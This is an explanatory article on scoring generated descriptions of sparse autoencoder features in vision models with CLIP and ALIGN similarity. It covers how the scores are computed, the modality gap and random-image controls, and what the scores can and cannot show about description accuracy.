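# Scoring Descriptions of Sparse Autoencoder Features with CLIP and ALIGN: What the Scores Can and Cannot Show

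## What is being judged when a feature description gets a CLIP or ALIGN score?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger model to split that activity into parts that people can name. For a model that handles images, an SAE yields thousands of these parts, which researchers call features. They usually have another model write a short description of each feature, such as "train tracks". Some of the descriptions are wrong. One easy way to check a description is to collect the images that activate its feature most and measure how similar the description is to them, using a model such as CLIP or ALIGN that can compare text with pictures. The average similarity is the description's CLIP or ALIGN score.

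A CLIP or ALIGN score compares the feature description with a handful of images. The feature itself enters the comparison only through the choice of those images, so it matters a good deal where they come from.

### What a feature is

A vision model converts an image into lists of numbers, called activations. A vision transformer, a common type of vision model, cuts the image into a grid of patches and computes a list for each patch at every layer. Each position in the list is called a neuron, and a neuron often stands for more than one thing. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A single concept can also spread over many neurons.

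An SAE rewrites each list as a weighted sum. In the notation of Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, an activation x becomes

x ≈ f₁(x)·n₁ + f₂(x)·n₂ + … + b

Each n is a fixed direction in the model's activation space, one per feature. Each f(x) is a number giving that feature's activation on this input, and b is a constant. The sum has to come close to the original list while using only a few features at a time. Some researchers limit the number of active features by adding a penalty for activity to the training loss. Zhang and colleagues set a hard limit instead. Their SAE has 131,072 features, and for each patch it keeps the 256 largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

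Nobody tells the SAE what any feature should mean. The hope is that the pressure to use few features pushes each of them towards one recognisable thing, and sometimes this clearly happens. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained an SAE with 24,576 features on CLIP's image encoder and found that feature number 20,652 responds to crashes. It is active on car accidents, plane crashes, cartoon drawings of crashes and damaged metal generally. These pictures have little in common in colour or shape, so "crash" looks like the right level of description. (CLIP is here the model under study. Elsewhere in this literature it is the judge, and sometimes it is both.)

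Joseph and colleagues compared CLIP neurons with SAE features by looking at the images that activate each most. The images for each neuron were mixed, while the SAE features picked out blond hair, or backgrounds of land or water. The comparison shows what an SAE can find, but it is weak evidence about the average SAE feature because they had selected these features for particular tasks.

### How an explainer writes a description

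A model called the explainer writes the description, relying mainly on the images that activate the feature most. Zhang and colleagues, for example, studied LLaVA-NeXT-8B, which takes images and text and answers in text. They ran 46,684 images through it, recorded every feature's activation on each of an image's 576 patches, and averaged over the patches. For each feature, they kept the five images with the highest average.

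Because the ranking uses average activation, images in which the feature covers a large area tend to rank above images in which it is intense but local. A feature with an activation of 10 on a single patch gets an average of about 0.017, while a feature with an activation of 1 on a hundred patches gets about 0.17. A different ranking rule could select a different five images.

Zhang and colleagues then blacked out the patches where the feature was not strongly active and asked a larger model, LLaVA-OV-72B, to find a common pattern in the masked images. If it found none, it could return "unable to produce explanations". A smaller language model shortened the other responses, so that a sentence beginning "The feature activates on the train tracks" became "Train tracks".

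Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, studied the image generator Flux 1 with a dictionary of 64,000 features. They left the whole image visible, painted the activations on top in blue, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write one explanation for the set of images.

A description can go wrong at any of these steps, and the choice of images is the easiest to overlook. Stevens and colleagues had found a "Brazil" feature in CLIP, active on images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana. They searched for a counterpart in DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, and found a feature active on the same pictures. But the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps, so they concluded that the feature does not reliably detect Brazilian symbols. Someone who saw only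 the Brazilian pictures might well have described the feature as "Brazil".

### How CLIP and ALIGN compare a text with an image

Both models consist of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder outputs a single vector, and the two vectors have the same number of dimensions, 512 in one widely used version of CLIP. The usual way to compare them is cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

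cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

In two dimensions, suppose an image has the embedding (3, 4) and a text has the embedding (4, 3). Their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A text at (4, −3) is at a right angle to the image and scores 0, while a text at (−3, −4) points the opposite way and scores −1. Doubling (4, 3) to (8, 6) leaves the score at 0.96 because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

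Two untrained encoders would place images and texts without any relation to each other. Contrastive training aligns them using large batches of N images, each with the text that accompanied it on the web. Each batch has N² possible pairings of an image with a text, of which N are real and N² − N are mismatched. Training pulls the vectors of the real pairs together and pushes those of the mismatched pairs apart. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained it with batches of 32,768 real pairs, so each step also included more than a billion mismatched ones.

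The loss resembles a multiple-choice test. For each image, training divides the cosine with every text in the batch by a number called the temperature, takes the exponential, and computes the share of the total that belongs to the image's own text. For example, in a batch of three, an image might have a cosine of 0.30 with its own text and 0.10 with each of the other two. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, its own text would have a share of about 90%. The loss is the negative logarithm of that share, averaged over the batch, plus a corresponding term that compares each text with every image.

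Adding 0.2 to all three cosines leaves the share unchanged. Training therefore controls how far the right text's cosine exceeds those of the wrong texts, but it puts much less constraint on the cosine's absolute level, which is what a CLIP score measures.

### The two judges

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) was developed at OpenAI. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs of images and texts by searching for 500,000 queries, mostly frequent words and phrases from English Wikipedia, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. They trained eight versions, five with a convolutional image encoder (ResNet) and three with a vision transformer, and released code and trained weights. A CLIP score therefore means little unless the reader knows which version produced it.

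Google's ALIGN followed within months. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes the same kind of training on different data. The texts are alt-texts, which Google's announcement of the model, *ALIGN* (Jia and Yang, 2021), explains as the copy that appears on a web page when an image fails to load. Jia and colleagues kept 1.8 billion pairs after light filtering and accepted that many texts would have little to do with their image. They consider the key difference from CLIP to be that ALIGN's data follow the natural distribution of alt-text, whereas CLIP's start from a list of concepts. They discarded texts of fewer than three words or more than twenty, so ALIGN never trained on a text as short as "train tracks".

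Outsiders cannot run Google's original ALIGN model. According to the model card for Kakao Brain's *ALIGN (base model)*, Google did not release the code, and its dataset is not public either. The ALIGN weights that anyone can download come from Kakao Brain, a Korean research company, which trained its own version on COYO-700M, an open collection of 700 million image-text pairs. According to the card, this version has the same architecture as Google's, but that is true only of a smaller Google model. Kakao Brain's version uses an EfficientNet-B7 image encoder and a BERT-base text encoder, according to an earlier card by Kakao Brain (2022), while Google's main model uses EfficientNet-L2 and BERT-Large.

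| | CLIP | Google's ALIGN | Kakao Brain's ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | ResNet or vision transformer | EfficientNet-L2 | EfficientNet-B7 |
| Text encoder | Transformer | BERT-Large | BERT-base |
| Training pairs | 400 million | 1.8 billion | 700 million |
| ImageNet accuracy | 76.2% | 76.4% | 68.6% |
| Public weights | Yes | No | Yes |

Kakao Brain's claim to match or beat Google's figures is partly true. Its model is well behind Google's main model at classifying ImageNet photographs, and close to the Google model of the same size, which reached 69.3%. It does better than both at picking the right caption for an MS-COCO image, with 61.2% against 58.6% for the main model and 55.4% for the smaller one. An ALIGN score from outside Google most likely comes from Kakao Brain's model, and results for Google's 2021 model apply to that model only roughly.

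The ALIGN model is also easy to confuse with AlignScore, an unrelated metric (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *AlignScore*). AlignScore measures whether one piece of text is factually consistent with another and uses no images.

### Why researchers want an automatic judge

Using CLIP to score descriptions comes from image captioning, where automatic metrics had mostly compared a machine's caption with captions people had written for the same image. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) compared the machine's caption directly with the image instead, and its scores tracked human ratings better than the older metrics did on several sets of photographs. Scoring without reference texts matters even more for SAE features, because anyone can write a decent caption for a photograph, but nobody has a list of correct descriptions for an SAE's features.

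The other reason is the number of features. The SAEs above have 24,576, 64,000 and 131,072 features, and Zhang and colleagues consider human analysis infeasible at the scale of the models they study. A rough calculation supports this. Hessel and colleagues could score about 4,000 image-caption pairs per minute on one consumer graphics card. With five images per feature, 131,072 features make 655,360 pairs, which would take less than three hours at that speed. A person who spent thirty seconds on each feature would need about 1,100 hours, and it would be better to have more than one person judge each feature. In practice, Zhang and colleagues computed CLIP scores for a subset of 5,000 features and had two people check 60 descriptions.

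### Description accuracy and feature interpretability

A description may score poorly because it is inaccurate or because the feature has no clear meaning to describe. Description accuracy is how well a description matches what activates the feature. Feature interpretability is whether the feature has a meaning that people can recognise.

An explainer given five photographs of wrecked cars for the crash feature might write "cars". The feature is clear, since most people who looked through its images would soon agree on what they share. But the description is wrong, because it leaves out the plane crashes and the cartoons and predicts activity on every parked car. A better explainer would solve the problem without any change to the SAE.

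An SAE feature might behave like the Inception neuron and activate on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The description "things seen from the front" would fit every top-activating image, but it would be nearly useless because the feature stays inactive for many other things seen from the front. The problem lies in the feature, since even a better explainer could only list two unrelated items.

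A CLIP or ALIGN score is evidence of how accurate a description is, but only for the images used to compute the score. It is only indirect evidence of whether the feature is interpretable. The top-activating images of a muddled feature have little in common, so a short description is unlikely to match them all closely, and the score tends to be low. But a poor description from the explainer also lowers the score of a clear feature, so a low score alone is not enough to tell whether the problem is the feature or the description.

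Researchers nevertheless use scores of descriptions to compare how interpretable whole methods are. Shabalin and colleagues had Gemini decide, one image at a time, whether the image matched the explanation, and used its accuracy as a measure of interpretability. This comparison is reasonable if the explainer describes each method's features equally well, but it missed a difference in what the features represent. SAE features scored about the same as those of ITDA, a rival technique that builds its dictionary directly from sample activations. On manual inspection, though, the ITDA features mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, and the SAE features for concrete objects such as hats and faces. This score came from a classifier and not from CLIP, but a CLIP score also depends only on how well a text fits some images, so there is no obvious reason why it would capture the difference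 better.

The explainer's option to return no description is the only step in these pipelines that directly addresses interpretability. When LLaVA-OV-72B returns "unable to produce explanations", that output is a fallible judgment about the feature, and CLIP has no description to score.

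## How is the score computed?

Computing a CLIP or ALIGN score involves a choice at every step, from ranking the images to averaging the cosines, and published studies do not always report these choices.

### From activations to a single number

The ranking usually relies on the feature's average activation over the patches of an image:

A(I) = (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_P)) / P

Here I is the image, P is the number of patches, and f(x) is the feature's activation on a patch. LLaVA-NeXT also processes enlarged crops of each image, but Zhang and colleagues left these out of the average. A feature that responds to detail visible only in the crops, such as small print on a sign, could therefore have the wrong images ranked highest.

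The researcher keeps the k images with the highest averages. The researcher may also mask these images, as some do for the explainer, so that the judge receives only the regions the feature responded to.

The judge's image encoder then turns each of the k images into a vector v, and its text encoder turns the description into a vector t. Zhang and colleagues used a version of CLIP called ViT-B/32, which takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts them into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. LLaVA's 576 patches form a 24 by 24 grid, so one CLIP patch covers about as much of the image as twelve LLaVA patches. If a feature is active on only one LLaVA patch, the visible part of the masked image is roughly a twelfth the size of one CLIP patch.

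Dividing each vector by its length gives it a length of 1, after which the cosine is simply the dot product. The score of one feature is the mean of its k cosines:

s = (cos(t, v₁) + cos(t, v₂) + … + cos(t, v_k)) / k

A study usually reports the mean of s over many features. This weights every feature equally, whether it is active on half of all images or only a few.

As an invented example, suppose a feature has the description "train tracks" and its five top-activating images have cosines of 0.27, 0.25, 0.24, 0.23 and 0.19 with that text. The score is their mean, 1.18 / 5 = 0.236. If the last image showed a picket fence and had a cosine of 0.10 instead, the score would fall to 0.218. With only five images, one odd image changes the score noticeably, and a reader can't tell from the average whether one image fits badly or all five fit slightly worse. Averaging the original 0.236 with scores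 of 0.200 and 0.260 from two other features gives a mean over features of 0.232, from which a reader can't tell how much the three scores differ.

Because t is the same in every term, s equals the dot product of t with the average of the normalised image vectors, so a programmer can average the image vectors first. Normalising that average again would be a mistake. The average of unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1, and stretching it back to 1 raises the score. If every pair among the five images has a cosine of 0.5, the squared length of the average is (5 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 25 = 0.6, and its length is about 0.77. Normalising again would then raise a score of 0.236 to 0.305 for the same images and description.

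### Three ways to report the same cosine

Some papers report the plain cosine and others multiply it by 100. CLIPScore, the captioning metric, uses a third scale:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(t, v), 0)

Hessel and colleagues multiplied the cosine by 2.5 to make the scores easier to read. The cosines in their captioning data ran from roughly 0 to 0.4, so the scores run from roughly 0 to 1. They never observed a negative cosine, but set negative values to zero as a precaution because a companion metric uses a harmonic mean, which would be undefined for negative values.

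| Cosine | Multiplied by 100 | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −5 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.236 | 23.6 | 0.59 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 0.45 | 45 | 1.125 |

The last row shows that a CLIPScore can exceed 1. Multiplying the cosine by a positive constant does not change which of two descriptions scores higher, but it changes how large the gap looks. A difference of 0.01 in the cosine becomes 1 point on the second scale and 0.025 on the third.

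Readers cannot tell a score's scale from its name. Zhang and colleagues call their metric "CLIP-Score" and report values such as 23.6. They describe it as a cosine similarity and mention no multiplication, but a cosine cannot exceed 1, so they must have multiplied it by something. The factor was probably 100, which gives a cosine of 0.236. If they had also applied CLIPScore's factor of 2.5, the cosine would be only 0.094, but nothing in their description suggests that they did.

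Hessel and colleagues also warn that their factor of 2.5 suits only ViT-B/32, since other versions of CLIP may produce a different range of cosines. Multiplying another version's cosine by 2.5 does not give a usefully comparable score.

### Two published recipes

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) say that they follow Zhang and colleagues in using CLIP to score descriptions. Both teams compute the cosine similarity between a description and the top five images, but their methods differ in most other respects.

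Ferrando and colleagues compared three ways of describing features in the image encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. The first is the familiar method of showing the top-activating images to an explainer. In the second, called steering, they feed the encoder a blank white image, add the feature's direction to the activations at every position, and ask the language model to describe what the image shows. The third combines the two by adding the feature's direction while the model processes the top-activating images.

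The researchers scored the descriptions on the top five images from a separate set of 50,000 ImageNet images. Using images that the explainer had already seen would have given the methods that use images an unfair advantage over steering. The researchers call this set the test set, although 50,000 is the size of ImageNet's validation set and the official test set has 100,000 images.

Zhang and colleagues don't describe using separate images to generate and score the descriptions. They ranked the same 46,684 images for both purposes, so CLIP appears to have scored each description on the five images used to generate it. A description of something those five images share by coincidence would score well, but would probably score worse on new images.

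| | Zhang and colleagues | Ferrando and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images ranked for scoring | 46,684, from LLaVA's training data and other datasets | 50,000, from ImageNet |
| Separate from the explainer's images | Apparently not | Yes |
| Images per feature | 5 | 5 |
| Judge | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| Description | Full or shortened, not stated | One sentence |
| Masking before scoring | Not stated | Yes in the text, no in the formula |
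| Scale | Cosine × 100 (inferred) | Cosine |

The row on masking is the hardest to resolve. Ferrando and colleagues write that they apply the feature's activation mask to each image, to focus on the relevant region, before computing its CLIP embedding. The mask keeps every patch where the activation is above zero. But in their formula, the input to the image encoder is I, the symbol for the whole image, with no mask. The formula may leave out the masking step, or the code may not perform it.

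The "Masks" and "Heatmaps" columns in their results table must refer to what the explainer saw, so the table doesn't show which images CLIP received. Steering has one CLIP score spanning both columns, which makes sense because it shows the explainer only a blank image. If the headings referred to the images CLIP received, steering should have two scores like the other methods.

The conference supplement to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) does not settle the matter either, but its link for the judge leads to CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger version than the one Zhang and colleagues used. Ferrando and colleagues have released their code, and a replication should take the masking step from that code rather than from the paper.

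Zhang and colleagues are similarly unclear about which image and description they compared. Their explainer received masked images, but they write only that they computed the similarity "between the interpretations and the image", which could mean the masked image or the whole one. They also had a small language model shorten the descriptions, but do not say whether CLIP received the long or the short version. Ferrando and colleagues leave less doubt about which text they scored. They told the explainer to begin with "The highlighted element in the image is a". The descriptions they print lack this opening, so they probably removed it before scoring, but they do not confirm it.

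The average score also depends on which features are included. A feature that is active on none of the images has no top-activating images, so it has no score. Ferrando and colleagues count 7,690 live features out of 8,192 in one of their SAEs. Zhang and colleagues scored only a subset of their features, and they acknowledge that they may have classed some working features as inactive because their image set was small.

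They also do not explain how they handled features that the explainer could not describe. The shortening step leaves "Unable to produce descriptions" unchanged, and CLIP still computes a cosine similarity for that sentence. A careful scorer would drop these features and report how many there were.

Putting two papers' scores on the same scale does not by itself make them comparable. Ferrando and colleagues report cosines of about 0.19, or 19 when multiplied by 100. This is not comparable with the 23.6 reported by Zhang and colleagues, because the judge, the images, the style of description and possibly the masking are different.

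### Using more than the top images

Five images out of 50,000 are the top 0.01%, so a score based on them contains no information about images on which the feature is weakly active or inactive. One way to include those images is to check whether similarity to the text rises and falls with the feature's activation.

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) ran a check of this kind while building a tool for finding biases in image datasets. They trained an SAE on CLIP's image encoder and averaged each feature's activation over the patches of an image. They then took six labeled image datasets, covering objects, textures, backgrounds, facial attributes, emotions and actions, and looked for the feature that best predicted each label on training images. They compared the activations with the CLIP similarity between the images and the text of the labels.

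The average Pearson correlation was 0.71. It measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and 0.71 means the line accounts for about half of the variation. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the values' ranks, was 0.65.

These figures are encouraging, but they come from a test of the activations, not of feature descriptions. Choi and Lim used the datasets' own labels as the texts and treated CLIP's similarity as a stand-in for the truth. Scoring a description instead takes the activations as given and tests the text. The activations and the similarities also both came from CLIP, so some of the agreement may reflect shared errors. A feature picked because it predicts a label well should also correlate with that label better than a typical feature does with its description.

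The method would be easy to adapt by replacing the label with a generated description. Take the crash feature from the previous section and two candidate descriptions, with invented numbers throughout:

| Image | Activation | Cosine with "cars" | Cosine with "crash" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car wreck | 8 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Motorway pile-up | 6 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Parked cars | 0 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Beach | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

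On the top two images, both descriptions score 0.285. Over all four images, the Pearson correlation with activation is 0.65 for "cars" and 0.93 for "crash". The correlation for "cars" is lower because the parked cars closely match that description but do not activate the feature.

Most features are inactive on most images, so a random sample may contain almost no active cases. A researcher can instead sample from each range of activation, for example by dividing the images into percentiles. They should then report whether they computed the correlation across individual images or across group averages. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the correlation across group averages will usually be higher for the same feature and description.

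### What changes with ALIGN

An ALIGN score uses the same formula, ranking, five images, description and averaging, and the same mask if there is one. Only the two encoders and their preprocessing change. Preprocessing includes resizing each image, scaling its pixel values and splitting the text into tokens for the text encoder.

The text encoder and image encoder must come from the same model. CLIP's text encoder and ALIGN's image encoder were not trained together, so the cosine similarity between their outputs would be meaningless, even if the vectors had the same number of dimensions.

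Some programs divide the cosine by the training temperature before returning it. CLIP and ALIGN learned their temperatures separately, so these outputs differ in scale for reasons unrelated to the description. It is safer to compute the cosine directly from each model's normalised vectors.

CLIPScore's factor of 2.5 does not apply to ALIGN, so an ALIGN score is easiest to interpret as a plain cosine similarity, reported with the name of the weights used to compute it.

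## What does a particular score mean?

A CLIP score of 0.236 is ordinary for a description that fits, though it looks poor on a scale from −1 to 1. An unrelated description might score 0.18. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how a mismatched pair scores with the same scoring model.

### Why mismatched pairs score above zero

CLIP puts images in one region of its embedding space and texts in another, a separation called the modality gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it on 5,000 photographs and their captions. The centres of the image and text vectors were 0.82 apart, which is a long way for vectors of length 1. Both regions are also narrow, with an average cosine of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions.

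These three numbers give a rough estimate of what a mismatched pair scores. The average cosine between a random image and a random text is the dot product of the two centres, and the squared length of each centre is almost exactly the average cosine within its region. So

0.82² ≈ 0.47 + 0.51 − 2 × (average mismatched cosine)

and the average mismatched cosine is about 0.15. It is above zero because the two regions lie on the same side of the space, even though the texts have nothing to do with the images.

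The same numbers limit how well a good match can score. After subtracting the centres, the remaining parts of the vectors have an average squared length of 0.53 for images and 0.49 for texts. Even if these parts pointed in the same direction for every matching pair, the average cosine could not exceed 0.15 + √(0.53 × 0.49), or about 0.66. (This assumes that all three numbers describe the same embeddings, which Liang and colleagues do not make entirely clear.)

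Real matches score much lower still, rarely above 0.4 in the captioning data of Hessel and colleagues. One reason is that a caption mentions only a little of what an image contains, so much of the image vector has no counterpart in the text. Another is that CLIP represents the same concept differently in images and in texts. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (*Same Concept, Different Directions*, 2026) trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, then looked for pairs of features that activated together on matching images and captions. The image and text features for baseball had a cosine of only 0.58. They found the same kind of mismatch in four models, including CLIP and SigLIP2.

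The score of a mismatched pair also varies from judge to judge. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), the average cosine between images and texts was close to zero, and the average within each type was about 0.3. The formula above then gives a distance of 0.77 between the centres, close to Liang and colleagues' 0.82. Two versions of CLIP can thus have similar modality gaps but quite different scores for mismatched pairs, so a researcher has to measure those scores for each judge.

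Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues argue that two randomly initialised encoders start out in different regions and that contrastive training keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to contrastive training itself. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) attribute it to captions that leave out much of what the image shows. They trained models on synthetic images of digits and found that the gap shrank as the captions mentioned more of each image's attributes. With complete captions, training could close a gap that was large at the start, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training preserves it. *Fill the Gap* (2025) still found the gap in several popular newer models.

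Another result from Schrodi and colleagues matters more for interpreting scores. When they shifted the embeddings to close the gap, the average similarity between images and texts rose, but the model did not get any better at matching them. A model that produces higher scores therefore does not necessarily score descriptions more accurately.

### The random-image control

Zhang and colleagues measured how mismatched images score by keeping each description and replacing the feature's five top-activating images with five random images from the same collection. They did this 30 times for their subset of 5,000 features. The average score was 18.2 for the random images, with a 99% confidence interval of ±0.01, and 23.6 for the top-activating images (both multiplied by 100).

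The informative number is the 5.4-point gap between real and random images. Saying that real images score 30% higher would be a mistake, for the same reason that 23.6 °C is not 30% warmer than 18.2 °C.

CLIP's temperature helps interpret the gap. It was 1/100 by the end of training, according to Liang and colleagues, so CLIP multiplies each cosine by 100 before taking the exponential. Each point of difference on Zhang and colleagues' scale therefore multiplies the odds of one image over another by e, about 2.7. If CLIP had to choose between two images for a description, with cosines of 0.236 and 0.182, the odds would favour the first by e^5.4, or about 220 to 1. These odds reflect CLIP's confidence, which may not match how often it is right, but they show that a cosine difference of a few hundredths can be large for CLIP.

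The ±0.01 interval is too narrow for most purposes because it includes only the variation from the random draw of images, not the variation from the choice of these 5,000 features. The real score of 23.6 has no interval.

If Zhang and colleagues masked the real images before scoring them, they may have left the random ones whole, since a feature may not be active anywhere in a random image. Some of the gap in scores would then come from the masking rather than from the images' content.

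### Colours and textures

Zhang and colleagues also had a language model sort the descriptions into six types. The gaps below are subtractions. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a segmentation model marked the part of each image that matched the description. Overlap is the area shared by that part and the feature's active region, divided by the total area the two cover together.

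| Type of description | Real images | Random images | Gap | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 24.4 | 18.1 | 6.3 | 0.20 |
| Object | 24.0 | 18.2 | 5.8 | 0.19 |
| Part | 23.5 | 18.1 | 5.4 | 0.21 |
| Material | 24.1 | 18.1 | 6.0 | 0.39 |
| Texture | 20.9 | 18.4 | 2.5 | 0.21 |
| Colour | 20.3 | 19.6 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| All | 23.6 | 18.2 | 5.4 | 0.20 |

Colour descriptions score barely higher on the real images than on random ones. In CLIP's odds, the gap is about 2 to 1 for colours and 330 to 1 for objects.

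The gap between scores on real images and on the random images used as a control is 5.1 points smaller for colour descriptions than for object descriptions. Colour descriptions score 3.7 points lower on the real images, which accounts for most of the difference. They also score 1.4 points higher on the random images, probably because a random photograph often contains some blue but seldom a train track. Zhang and colleagues also report that their low-level features, such as those for colours and shapes, are active in most images, so random images are not really mismatches for these features.

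Those lower scores could mean that the descriptions are bad. For example, the explainer might write "blue" for a feature that responds to swimming pools. The scores could also be low because CLIP gives colour little weight, even though the descriptions are right. We can't tell which from the score, because it combines the description, the images and the judge into one number, and a fault in the description or a weakness in the judge lowers it.

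The scoring model may itself be biased. Schrodi and colleagues found that most of the 98 contrastive models they tested are biased towards objects, meaning that sharing an object affects the similarity of two images more than sharing an attribute does. They trace this to captions, which usually name the main object and only sometimes its colour. When they trained models on captions that always mentioned one attribute, the models became biased towards that attribute instead. A scoring model with an object bias would give a correct colour description a small gap.

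Tests of how well CLIP recognises colour give mixed results. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) reports that CLIP classified objects 7.1 percentage points more accurately when the text gave their colour than when it gave their material. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) examined which part of an image CLIP relied on for phrases such as "red object" and found that CLIP handled colour better than shape, material, size or position. But in *Real Classification by Description* (2024), CLIP did only slightly better than chance at naming the colours of bird parts. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports that CLIP also largely fails to treat black, white and grey as colours.

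Printed words can also interfere with CLIP's recognition of colour. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a test with the made-up word "zarp" printed in ten different colours. Given a choice between "zarp" and the names of the colours, CLIP chose "zarp" every time. So CLIP probably recognises the colour of a whole object fairly well, but does worse when the colour belongs to a small part or competes with lettering. A colour feature could involve any of these cases.

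CLIP is worse at recognising materials than its general reputation suggests. In *One-shot recognition of any material anywhere using contrastive learning with physics-based rendering* (2022), CLIP identified 30% of the materials in a dataset correctly, while a small network trained for the task identified 50%. Yet material descriptions have one of the largest gaps in the table. Perhaps words like "brick" are also associated with particular objects and scenes, which CLIP recognises easily.

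Texture descriptions overlap with the active regions about as well as object descriptions do, so the small gap between their scores is probably due largely to the judge. Colour descriptions have half the overlap of object descriptions, so some of them may really be worse, unless the segmentation model is also bad at finding colours. People checked only 60 descriptions, too few to settle this for any one type.

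### Do later layers have better descriptions?

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained separate SAEs on three layers of LLaVA-NeXT and analysed 100 features.

| Layer | CLIP score | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.82 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 24.92 | 0.31 |
| 32 | 26.55 | 0.40 |

Both scores rise with depth, which could happen even if the explainer's descriptions were equally accurate at every layer. Early layers may contain more features for edges, colours and textures, and later layers more features for the kinds of objects that CLIP recognises well.

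A change in the mix of description types can't fully explain these scores. Colour and texture descriptions score about 3.4 points below object descriptions in the main experiment, so their share would have to be about 60 percentage points higher at layer 8 than at layer 25 to explain why layer 8 averages 2.1 points lower. No type in the main experiment averages more than 24.4, so no mix of these types could average 26.55.

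The features could still become easier for CLIP within each type. For example, an early object feature might respond to curved metal things and a late one to bicycles. This explanation fits the scores from layer 8 to layer 25, where the CLIP score rises by 2.1 points and the overlap hardly changes. Both scores rise from layer 25 to layer 32, as they would if the descriptions became more accurate. But overlap also tends to be higher for features that cover a larger area, and later features may cover more.

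The comparison has other weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues compare all three layers with the same control score of 18.2, although control scores ranged from 18.1 to 19.6 across types of description. They also give no confidence intervals for the three scores. If the scores of individual features have a standard deviation of 3 points, which is only a guess, and each layer had 100 features, the difference between two layers would have a 95% margin of about ±0.8. The rise would then be too large to attribute to chance.

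But the scores can also change for reasons other than chance. Layer 25 scores 24.92 here and 23.6 in the main experiment, which used a different SAE and a different set of features. That 1.3-point difference at one layer is nearly as large as the differences between layers.

Comparisons between models raise the same problem. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 28.01 against a control of 17.71 for InstructBLIP, and 27.99 against 18.22 for Qwen-2.5-VL. These gaps of about 10 points are nearly twice the gap for LLaVA-NeXT. They may reflect better descriptions, or just features that are easier for CLIP to match with text.

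### Gaps, ranks and intervals

Three statistics make a set of scores easier to interpret. Suppose a researcher has descriptions of five features, plus descriptions of 95 other features from the same SAE, and scores the top-activating images for each of the five against all 100 descriptions. All the numbers here are invented.

| Description | Score | Average of the other 99 | Gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
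| Beach | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.070 | 1 |
| Train tracks | 0.236 | 0.176 | 0.060 | 1 |
| Wheel | 0.228 | 0.183 | 0.045 | 14 |
| Wood grain | 0.220 | 0.185 | 0.035 | 3 |
| Blue | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.010 | 2 |
| Average | 0.227 | 0.183 | 0.044 | |

The gap is the score minus the average score of the other descriptions on the same images. This is a shuffled-description control, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept the description and changed the images. The choice matters for individual features because shuffling descriptions corrects for images that are close to almost any text, but only changing the images corrects for texts that are close to almost any image. A researcher who has scored every description on every feature's images can correct for both.

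The rank is the position of the feature's own description when all 100 descriptions are ordered by score. By chance, a description would come first 1% of the time and have an average rank of about 50. Ranks suit a contrastive judge because it was trained to score the right text above the wrong ones, whatever the absolute scores. Hessel and colleagues recount a precedent in image captioning, where earlier researchers trained systems on the idea that a good caption should identify its own image among others.

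A description's gap and rank can disagree in useful ways. "Blue" has the smallest gap but ranks second, so the judge barely separates the descriptions on these images but still puts the right one near the top. This suggests the judge gives colour little weight, which is plausible given Schrodi and colleagues' finding that models with a stronger bias towards objects were not clearly worse at recognising attributes. "Wheel" has a respectable gap but ranks fourteenth, so thirteen other descriptions fit its images better. It may be too narrow a description for a feature that responds to whole vehicles.

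However, a description's rank depends on the others it is compared with. If the SAE has several features for railways, "rails" and "railway line" may push a good description like "train tracks" down to third. If all the other descriptions are about food, almost any description related to transport will rank first. Researchers who report ranks should explain how they chose the other descriptions.

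The third statistic is a bootstrap confidence interval, which accounts for the choice of features. The researcher draws five features at random from the five in the table, allowing repeats, and averages their gaps. One draw might be blue, blue, train tracks, beach and wheel, with an average of 0.039. The interval is the middle 95% of the averages from thousands of draws, which runs from about 0.025 to 0.061.

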